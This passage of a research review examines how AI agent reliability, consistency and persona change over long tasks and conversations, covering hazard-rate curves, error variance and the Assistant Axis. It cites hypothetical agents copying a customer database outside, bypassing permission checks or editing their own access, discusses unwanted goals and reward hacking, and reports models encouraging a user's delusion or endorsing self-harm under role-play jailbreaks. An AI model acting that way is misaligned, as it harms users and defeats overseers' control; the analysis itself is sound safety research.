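In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and gave up the constant hazard. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone would not have been enough. What persuaded Ord was that $k$ came out below 1 for every single model. Three agents with the same 50% horizon but different values of $k$ would have these success rates:

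| Task length | $k=1$ | $k=0.6$ | $k=0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If the hazard does fall during a run, an agent that has worked for ten hours without failing is less likely to fail in the eleventh hour than it was in the first.

The data don't clearly favor either curve, though. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted better for seven models, and METR's own curve fitted better for another seven. Barry (2026), in a METR research note, also found that the two predicted held-out results about equally well. But they differ greatly at high reliability, where the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Another problem Hamilton warned about turned out to matter more. Longer tasks in these data also tend to be harder, so the effect of time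 is mixed up with the effect of difficulty.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are hard, with a constant failure rate of 1 per hour, and half are easy, with a constant rate of 0.1 per hour. The last column gives the proportional rate at which overall success falls as tasks get longer, which is the hazard an analyst would infer from the overall success curve.

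| Task length | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 5% | 74% | 40% | 0.16 |

The apparent hazard falls by more than two-thirds, even though the hazard doesn't fall on any individual task. By three hours, almost all the successes are on easy tasks, so the curve declines at nearly the rate for easy tasks.

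Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any success curve of METR's form with $\beta$ at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. Zhao also proved that when tasks share one Weibull shape $k$ but differ in difficulty, the $k$ fitted to the pooled curve is a lower limit on the $k$ within each task. A pooled value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises during a task, and measuring the same curve more precisely would not show which. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the pooled fit gave $k=0.53$, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

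METR's tasks differ a great deal in difficulty for a given agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin flip, six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of those tasks.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Across that range, an agent's hazard per minute of human time will seem to fall steeply, whether or not its hazard falls during a run.

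*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) shows the same flattening with exact step counts. Mittal tested nine older models on four kinds of synthetic task, at set lengths of up to 32 steps. A constant hazard fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. However, Mittal's projections for longer work fall from 42% success at 8 steps to 36% at 15, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. The implied hazard drops from about 2.2% per step between 8 and 15 steps to 0.3% between 30 and 100. This drop probably comes from averaging over strong and weak combinations. If every combination had the mean reliability of 0.61 per step, only 2% of runs would succeed at 8 steps.

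### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. If the agent in the example with easy and hard tasks attempts every three-hour task twice, it succeeds both times on 28% of them, well above the 16% expected if every task had the same 40% success rate. It also succeeds on 28% of six-hour tasks in a single attempt. When each task's hazard is constant, two fresh three-hour runs carry the same total risk as one six-hour run, so the two rates match for any mixture of tasks.

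If the hazard rises within a task, the second half of a six-hour run is riskier than the first, so two fresh three-hour runs are more likely to both succeed than one six-hour run is to succeed. A single run with the same chance of success as the two short runs would then be shorter than six hours. If the hazard falls, it would be longer than six hours. In Zhao's model, this equivalent run is $2^{1/k}$ times as long as each short run, which gives 4.2 hours for $k=2$ and 9.5 hours for $k=0.6$.

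Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's runs, with 170 and 228 tasks, both of which predate the November 2026 figures. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval for $1/k$ entirely above 1, which is where a falling hazard would put it. That is a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one. For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1, as they would if the hazard rose:

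| Runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the older release, pairs from different batches gave a $1/k$ of about 0.30, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at a 74-minute task.

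The bottom row shows a serious weakness. For some tasks, METR estimated the human times rather than measuring them, and the result for the newer release disappears whether those tasks are left out or are the only ones kept. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved towards 1. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a changing mix of tasks may explain this, but could not establish either.

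The test also depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Separate runs of a task are independent | Anything that makes runs agree, such as a shared software fault, looks like a rising hazard |
| The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length | The comparison between lengths breaks down, with an error in either direction |
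| Reruns and exclusions are unrelated to outcomes, and harder long tasks don't get extra runs | The error could go either way, though in Zhao's examples a constant hazard looked like a falling one |
| The mix of task sources doesn't distort the curve as tasks get longer | In one pair of examples, a true $1/k$ of 0.5 came out as 0.32 or 0.70 |
| Human times are accurate | Random mistakes in timing hide a rising hazard, while some other kinds of error have no effect |
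| The overall success curve has METR's form | The estimate is off by an unknown amount |

Comparing runs from different batches, which started at least an hour apart, guards against faults confined to one batch but not against anything that affects all the batches. Zhao's check for correlation within batches was also weak, detecting a true excess correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of models and analyses.

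Even if all of this holds, $k$ describes what happens during a run only if a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task. METR's data can't test this assumption because no task appears in it at two lengths. Without the assumption, a $k$ above 1 means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than in proportion to the time they take humans. For example, a four-hour task may depend on an insight that two-hour tasks rarely require, and an agent that lacks it was going to fail from the start. Zhao's work removes the main support for a falling hazard, but a rising hazard is still possible and has yet to be tested.

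### Which runs are still in the sample

Plots of behaviour by turn or step, including those used to study persona drift, have a similar problem, because the runs averaged at turn 40 may not be the same runs averaged at turn 1.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a version of the marshmallow test 84,540 times. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or hold out for a larger one. Agents took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%, so the average risk at each later step was below 1%. The risk could fall this way without any agent becoming more patient, because the figures pool eight models under 64 conditions each. Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, were especially prone to giving in early, and once those runs had ended, the remaining runs came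 from agents that were more patient on average.

Agents gave craving or impulse as the reason for 43% of early failures and 16% of late ones. This drop could partly reflect the same selection, and not only a change in how agents reason, because impulse was also the most common reason in the two models that gave in early. Bogdanov and colleagues' hazard regression adjusts for the differences they recorded, model and condition, but not for any others.

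Lasting differences between conversations seem to be common. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, used a simulated user to continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges. When the model's first reply had broken one of the benchmark's requirements, about 68% of its replies at each later turn did too. The subject of the conversation or self-conditioning could explain this. In either case, a researcher who stopped every conversation at its first violation would see the violation rate fall over time, because the conversations most prone to violations would already have ended.

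In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, simulated users often ended conversations early because the support was poor. The scores of one model, Doubao-Pro, fell only slightly from turn to turn. If its worst conversations ended first, its scores could have fallen further in a fixed set of conversations. *EmoHarbor* plots how many conversations reached each turn, so readers can see how much the sample shrank.

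Selection can also make behaviour look worse as runs get longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. Suppose half the runs have a constant error rate of 1% per step and finish in 20 steps, while the other half have a constant rate of 5% and take 80 steps. The average error rate is 3% at step 10 but 5% at step 50, when only the second group is still running. A plot of these averages would look like drift, even though the error rate within each run never changes.

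A partial remedy is to follow one set of conversations. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users' requests develop, tracks conversations with at least five user turns over those five turns. This keeps the sample the same, though it may not resemble conversations that ended sooner. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) instead uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate for safety over ten turns, which multiplies together the share of remaining conversations that stay safe at each turn. The estimate can include conversations that end for other reasons, but only if they carried the same risk as those that continued. *EmoHarbor*'s dissatisfied users would violate that condition. The estimate also pools easy and hard conversations, so a falling hazard remains ambiguous.

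Researchers can also overstate how much evidence a per-turn curve contains. Each turn depends on those before it, so 100 conversations of 50 turns provide less evidence than 5,000 independent observations (*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, 2026). Researchers can avoid this error by calculating the uncertainty from whole conversations instead of single turns.

### The same task at several lengths

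To find out whether the risk of failure at each step rises or falls as a task goes on, researchers need to test the same task at several lengths, with many runs at each. Zhao proposes nested versions, in which the one-hour task is the opening of the two-hour task, and so on. For each task separately, researchers could then count how many of the runs still on course at one checkpoint fail before the next. They could also insert errors on purpose, as in the running-sum experiment, to measure how often agents recover.

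In the most agent-like task in Mittal's experiment, the model follows a hidden chain of links and can find each link only by inspecting the previous one. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at 2 and 4 steps, but its success rate fell to 87% at 8 steps and 13% at 16. If the risk of failure at each step were constant, 87% success at 8 steps would imply about 75% at 16, so the risk appears to rise. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts at each length, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

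Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weaker evidence because the figures include steps that came after an error. An agent that had the same risk of a first error at every step, and could not recover from one, would show the same kind of decline.

Even with nested tasks, the fourth hour of a task may contain harder work than the first. Researchers can check this by giving a fresh agent the fourth hour's work, along with a correct version of everything that comes before it. Runs of the same task can also differ, because one may settle on a good plan in the first ten minutes and another on a bad one. If the runs with bad plans fail first, the hazard falls for the same reason as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Researchers could measure how much the runs differ by saving the agent's state at several points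 and restarting many copies from each.

Placing the same test case at different points in a run is a simpler way to measure rule-breaking. The museum could plant the same pair of nearly identical entries at step 10 in some runs and at step 700 in others, chosen at random, and compare the rates of unauthorised deletion. It would have to use a copy of the catalogue. It would also have to let every run continue after a violation, because otherwise the agents that reached step 700 would be mainly the careful ones.

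## Whether behaviour becomes more or less variable with length

GPT-5 succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about a third of the longer METR tasks. Findings on whether such variation grows with length seem to conflict. A model's next token usually becomes more predictable as a single response goes on, but across repeated runs, its failures are less alike on the tasks where it reasons or acts for longest.

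### The branching factor

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

An even choice between $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$, so $e^H$ is the effective number of options for a distribution with entropy $H$. In the "Sorry" or "Sure" example, the base model has two effective options. The aligned model splits its probability 90–10, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats, or about 1.4 effective options.

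Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply this to whole outputs. Their branching factor for an output $Y$ of $N$ tokens is

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y_1,\dots,Y_N)}{N}\right),$$

which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average position. They estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs they computed the entropy at every position. For long ones they used the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

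A low branching factor still leaves room for a huge number of outputs. At $B=1.2$, a 1,000-token answer has as much uncertainty as a choice among $1.2^{1000} \approx 10^{79}$ equally likely texts. Many of them might differ only in wording, and the branching factor doesn't distinguish differences in wording from differences in meaning.

### Narrowing within a response

Yang and colleagues tested base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with banned words and continuations of random strings. The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the aligned models. At the start of an output it could be ten times as high, with about 12 effective options before alignment training and 1.2 after.

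In most cases the branching factor fell as the output continued. It fell in base models as well as aligned ones, and even on random strings, so alignment training can't be the whole explanation. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. They conclude that models narrow their own options by conditioning on their own text. The test doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the random tokens were meaningless as well as not written by the model. Ordinary human prose would have been a useful comparison.

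Alignment training mostly sets the level from which this decline starts. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked two model families for random numbers, using 100 different lead-ins for each of 15 tasks. The numbers the base models gave most often depended heavily on the lead-in. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all lead-ins gave the same distribution, which closely matched one the base model had already produced for some lead-in. Later training mostly raised the probability of that distribution's peaks, though not when the range was 1 to 500.

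New information can raise the branching factor again. In one small agent test, Yang and colleagues told a model planning a warehouse robot's route either that all was going to plan or that a cart was blocking the corridor. The bad news raised the branching factor of the next continuation, but less so in heavily aligned models, where the effect was sometimes close to zero. An agent gets new tool results throughout its run, so its branching factor may not decline as steadily as it does in an uninterrupted answer.

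### Resampling late in an output

Sampling a new ending late in an answer might achieve little if the model has few options left by then. Yang and colleagues took exam answers from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens and had the model write new endings. Accuracy dropped in both cases, more sharply at 200 tokens. They interpret this as a sign that the model was already committed to one path and that departing from that path late causes errors.

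The drop in accuracy is puzzling, though. If a model samples 200 tokens and then samples a fresh ending in the same way, the result has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary answer, so average accuracy should not change. Something else must have differed, such as the sampling settings, the length limit or the choice of answers to cut. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that late resampling lowers accuracy.

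There is a better argument for their practical advice to branch early. Fixing more of the text never increases uncertainty about the final answer, on average over the texts the model might have written so far. If 32 samples share their first 200 tokens, they share any mistake in those tokens, and their answers will on average be no more varied than those of 32 samples generated from scratch, and usually less.

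### Bias and variance in failed runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared separate runs of the same task. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of single runs around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, totalled over all the questions or tasks:

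$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}.$$

If an agent's code passes a unit test (a small automatic check of a program) with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Variance's share of the error on that test is therefore $p$. Over many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent ran the task again.

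Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), fixed software problems from SWE-bench, and answered questions about topics such as being disconnected. Each item had at least 30 runs. The researchers measured length in output tokens for the questions and in rounds of action for the software tasks. They sorted the items by average length, divided them into equal groups and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length on all of these benchmarks, though at different rates.

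They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that searches step by step for the minimum of a function. Error-incoherence rose during these runs too. But the models generated each token deterministically, so the variance came from different starting points rather than from repeated runs.

With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from $E$ answers cut the variance to about $1/E$, as expected, and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance each made up half the error, averaging ten answers would lower error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) from 50% to 9%. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because an action such as deleting a file either happens or doesn't.

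### Confident runs that disagree

Suppose a museum asks an agent to date a bronze lamp. The agent can start from the maker's mark, the style, the soil on the base or an old letter, and each leads to a different century. In each new run, it is equally likely to pick any of the four. After that, it gives its preferred next token a probability of 98% at every position.

The branching factor in each run falls from 4 at the first choice to 1.1 afterwards, so each report settles on a line of argument and follows it steadily to a date. Across 30 reports, however, the same agent arrives at four different dates. These findings are compatible because the branching factor describes the next token given everything so far, while error-incoherence compares the outcomes of runs that began the same way.

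Longer tasks can increase the disagreement without raising the branching factor much. If a run contains one choice between two equally likely options every 500 tokens, and every other token is fixed, the branching factor is only 1.0014, but a 5,000-token run has ten such choices and 1,024 possible paths. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a model that picks one token 99% of the time has a branching factor close to 1, even if the other 1% leads somewhere completely different.

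Real agents sometimes behave like this. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reset the software to the same state before each run. On an expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times. *SaaS-Bench* explains that early actions determine which later ones are possible. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measured how closely agents kept to the standard route through a task. Adherence varied most between runs on tasks with mixed results (a standard deviation of 0.109), less on tasks that agents always failed (0.099) and least on those they always completed (0.086). These differences are small and come from three runs per task. Because adherence varied even on tasks that agents always failed, an agent that always fails doesn't necessarily take the same route each time.

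Yang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length gave more consistent results across separate runs on science questions than a model of the same size with ordinary alignment training. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 27.1 points, against 31.5. However, this compares two different models, and the reasoning model was also more accurate. Hägele and colleagues compare long and short reasoning within one model, and look only at the errors that remain.

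### Longer reasoning or harder questions

Models reason for longer on harder questions, and their accuracy falls as their reasoning gets longer. The rise in error-incoherence might therefore not be caused by length.

For a single unit test, a lower pass rate means a lower variance share, so the result doesn't follow trivially from more failures, as one online commenter suggested it did. But the mix of questions matters. The paper also assumes that every answer key is correct. If a few easy questions had wrong keys, a strong model would be marked wrong on them in every run, which would make errors on easy questions look consistent.

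To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy was about the same. This is possible because accuracy is averaged over questions. If short runs always get question A right and question B wrong, while long runs get each right half the time, both groups are 50% accurate. Error-incoherence is then zero for the short runs and 50% for the long ones.

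The split controls for differences between questions but not for differences between runs. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. Uncertainty might also cause a model to write more, rather than the other way round.

In the closest thing to an experiment on length, however, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A larger budget also gives a model more room to catch mistakes, which could be offsetting any instability caused by the extra length. Still, the evidence that unusually long reasoning is a warning sign of an unstable answer is much stronger than the evidence that extra reasoning makes answers unstable.

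### What the score counts as variance

Hägele and colleagues found the same rise with length under several scoring rules, but the level depends on the rule. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on KL divergence, which can't handle a probability of zero, so they replace zeros with about $10^{-12}$. This substitution has a large effect when a model answers with a single letter. The table applies their definitions to one question.

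| Right answers across runs | Wrong answers | Variance share, squared error | Variance share, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All the same | 90% | 100% |
| 60% | All the same | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | All the same | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | All the same | 10% | 11% |
| 25% (the lamp) | Split evenly among three | 50% | 93% |

Under the KL version, nearly all the error counts as variance when the right answer is clearly the most common one. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake would be scored as completely incoherent in its errors.

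This matters most for claims about model size. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the last trend noisy. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that error-incoherence fell with size in four of five difficulty groups for another family, Gemma 3. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the paper's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. These results are compatible because a small model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of zero, while a large one that is right 90% of the time scores 90% or more. Most people would call the large model at least as dependable.

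Graham and colleagues also note that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every sample, and indifference might explain this as well as confusion would. On 175 questions chosen to avoid both problems, models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 1.06 effective positions per question over 20 samples. Those questions were short, so the result is weak evidence about long runs.

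### Accidents or a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues argue from their results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. A capable system that pursued a wrong goal should fail consistently, which would show up as bias, but errors on long tasks lean towards variance. More capable systems will take on longer tasks, and greater scale doesn't reliably make their errors consistent. On this view, researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training goals, because a system can pursue a goal consistently if developers trained it to.

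The argument holds only if bias in these tests is a fair stand-in for a wrong goal. RobertM objects that bias can come from lack of ability. A model that always confuses two isotopes is biased on chemistry questions without having a wrong goal. The paper itself says that its tasks involved no meaningful reward misspecification. Apart from the safety questions, then, the experiments offered few opportunities to observe the kind of failure that should become rarer if the argument is right.

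A high variance share also doesn't show that a failure was accidental. Suppose an agent behaves well in 999 of 1,000 runs, but in the remaining run it skilfully copies a customer database to an outside server. By the squared-error rule, 99.9% of its error is variance. Any rare failure has a similarly high variance share, however purposeful it is.

Failures that vary between runs can also have a consistent direction. For example, an agent might exceed its permissions in all 30 test runs, ten times by using a stored password, ten by switching off a check and ten by editing its own access rights. Variance makes up a third of the squared error if the score records which method the agent used, but none of it if the score records only whether the agent stayed within its permissions. A developer who wants to know whether an agent has an unwanted aim would have to score the aim, which is much harder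 to specify than a unit test.

In replies to RobertM's post, the paper's authors conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and they revised their summary. They defended the main argument that a model with high variance and low bias is in a much better position, since any unwanted goal would differ between copies and over time. The point about copies is reasonable, because an aim that appears in one run out of 1,000 gives separate runs little basis for working together. The claim about variation over time is weaker, because one author said they had not studied whether the errors within a single transcript resemble each other. That author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. An agent could keep to an unwanted course throughout a run of several hundred steps even if no other run repeated it.

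Variance also has more than one possible cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates agents that lose track of information they were given, agents that never look for the information they need, and agents that have the information and still choose badly. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision, then giving agents that still fail a way to ask for more. The post predicts that lost information explains most of the variance in long runs, but offers no data. The test is much like restating the museum's rule at step 739, and researchers could run it on failed trajectories they already have.

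## Persona drift in long conversations and coding sessions

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its default or assigned character during an interaction. Alignment training sets the default, usually a helpful and rather reserved assistant, and instructions can assign a different character. Comparing the results of separate runs doesn't show whether a model drifts within one of them.

### The assistant character and assigned roles

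Suppose a museum has a chatbot that plays a Roman lamp-maker for school groups. After 40 questions, it stops mentioning its workshop and answers like any other assistant. It has drifted from its assigned role towards its trained default. A second chatbot, with no assigned role, helps visitors plan their day. After a lonely visitor talks to it all evening, it promises to be with them forever. It has drifted from the assistant character. If another visitor mentions a recent death and the chatbot drops its cheerful tone, its style may have changed just as much, but for a good reason. A measure that only compares early replies with late ones would count all three changes as drift.

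In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied whether models keep an assigned persona over long conversations. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

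The models drifted out of character, in most respects faster when the user wanted practical help. On a personality test, their answers moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers the same model gave with no role. The conversations fitted easily into the models' context windows, so the models could still read the role descriptions. At the start, models playing a role answered more unsafe requests than they normally would, but their refusal rate rose towards its usual level as they drifted. Drift made the models safer in this case, so whether it is dangerous depends on which character the model is drifting away from.

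### Two chatbots talking for eight rounds

In an early experiment, described in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, text at the start of the context that sets how the model should behave. For example, one prompt might tell its copy to reply in French, and the other might tell its copy to be joyful. For each of the eight rounds, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

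Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B followed its system prompt less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its conversation partner's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably by imitating the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism of causing persona drift. When a transformer chooses a token, each attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Let $\pi$ be the share on the system prompt. In one head of a smaller Llama model, $\pi$ dropped sharply after each message from the partner but stayed almost level while the model wrote its reply. If the head had spread its attention evenly over the text, $\pi$ would have fallen with every token, whoever wrote it. New text from outside therefore seems to matter more than length alone.

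It is still a hypothesis that this attention decay causes the drift. The two occurred together, but the attention figures come from 12 conversations with a different model. The researchers tried raising the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, so that at $k=0.5$ a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made Llama-2-70B follow its prompt better but somewhat lowered its score on a general knowledge test. The improvement doesn't show that attention decay caused the drift, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction whatever had weakened it. Repeating the system prompt did about as well, and did better in later rounds.

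### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt. They used another model to discard answers that did not express the role.

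At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The researchers averaged these over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave with no role. The role vectors differed mainly along one line, from fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards to sober ones such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant lay close to the sober end. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages,

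$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

and the projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ gives the position of any activation $h$ along it. A high value means that the model's internal state resembles the one it has when it answers as itself.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of $v$ to the models' activations as they generated text. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to come from São Paulo. Steering base models along $v$ made them more likely to describe helpful people such as therapists. Alignment training seems to have built the assistant partly from characters already present in the base model.

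They then followed the models' positions turn by turn. A stronger model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The researchers averaged the activations over each reply, then over all conversations that had reached that turn, and projected the result onto the axis. (Conversations that ended early drop out of these averages, so selection could affect the curves.)

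The models drifted only slightly from the assistant end in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, and with each of the three models used to play the user.

### Build-up or response to content

A curve that falls over 15 turns suggests that an effect is accumulating. To investigate this, Lu and colleagues predicted the model's position in its next reply from the content of 15,000 user messages. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

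Two hypothetical models show why the second figure matters. One model's position depends only on the latest message and is 2 after a question about code and −2 after a message about grief. The other model's position rises by 1 with each message about code and falls by 1 with each message about grief.

| Latest message | Responds to the message: position | Change | Builds up: position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
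| Code | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Grief | −2 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Grief | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Grief | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Code | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the model that responds to the message, "grief" determines the position but not the change. This matches the real data in both pattern and numbers. The message should explain about 12% of the variation in the change if it explains 65% of the variation in position, the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, and everything else is random from turn to turn.

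This is good evidence against a steady push from the user's messages, but it doesn't rule out every kind of build-up. If the model's own replies were slowly pulling it away from the assistant character, that wouldn't show up as a link between the user's message and the change. The latest message also reflects the earlier conversation, so some of its predictive power could come from that history. For example, a user who writes "You're still hedging" at turn 12 is reacting to the previous 11 replies. A cleaner test would be to send that same message in a fresh conversation and after 11 turns about code.

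One of the paper's case studies comes fairly close to such a test. A user instructed Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, which moved it far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back. Qwen had complied with the earlier harmful questions, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated samples. A long conversation can therefore undo drift as well as cause it. Recovery took several turns, which suggests that the earlier conversation has some influence too.

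Dongre and colleagues, whose model of drift includes a restoring force, also found no steady growth in drift. At each turn, they measured the KL divergence between the tested language model and GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band over about ten turns of simulated shopping and flight booking. High values tended to fall at the next turn, which they took as a sign of the restoring force. But random variation around a fixed level produces the same tendency, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The flat curves are evidence against runaway drift over ten turns, but they don't show that a restoring force exists.

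If persona drift depends mostly on content, longer conversations increase it mainly because they are more likely to reach a subject that moves the model away from its default persona. A hundred turns about code may cause less drift than five about whether the model is conscious.

### Harmful replies and activation capping

Lu and colleagues next tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harm. They gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, recorded its position, then followed up with a harmful request. Across 2,750 openings and 440 requests, the models gave more harmful replies the further they were from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. The role also matters, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant but "demon" led to more harmful replies.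 These conversations had only two turns, so they don't test whether harm increases with length.

The longer case studies are more disturbing, though they are only examples. As a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up, Qwen began to encourage the belief and told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

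Activation capping is a way to prevent such movement without retraining. While the model is writing, software changes each activation by the rule

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0),$$

where $v$ now has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. An activation at 8 stays as it is, because the minimum is 0. An activation at 3 gives a minimum of −2, so the rule adds $2v$ and moves it up to 5. The researchers set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical position and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

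Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 harmful requests that came with a role designed to make the model comply. It did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and the cap by trying many settings on the same tests, so the result on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

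In replays of the long case studies, the capped models gave safer answers to the same user messages, but the evidence on long conversations comes from only a handful of cases. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning. Capping also requires access to a model's internals.

### Asking a coding agent about itself

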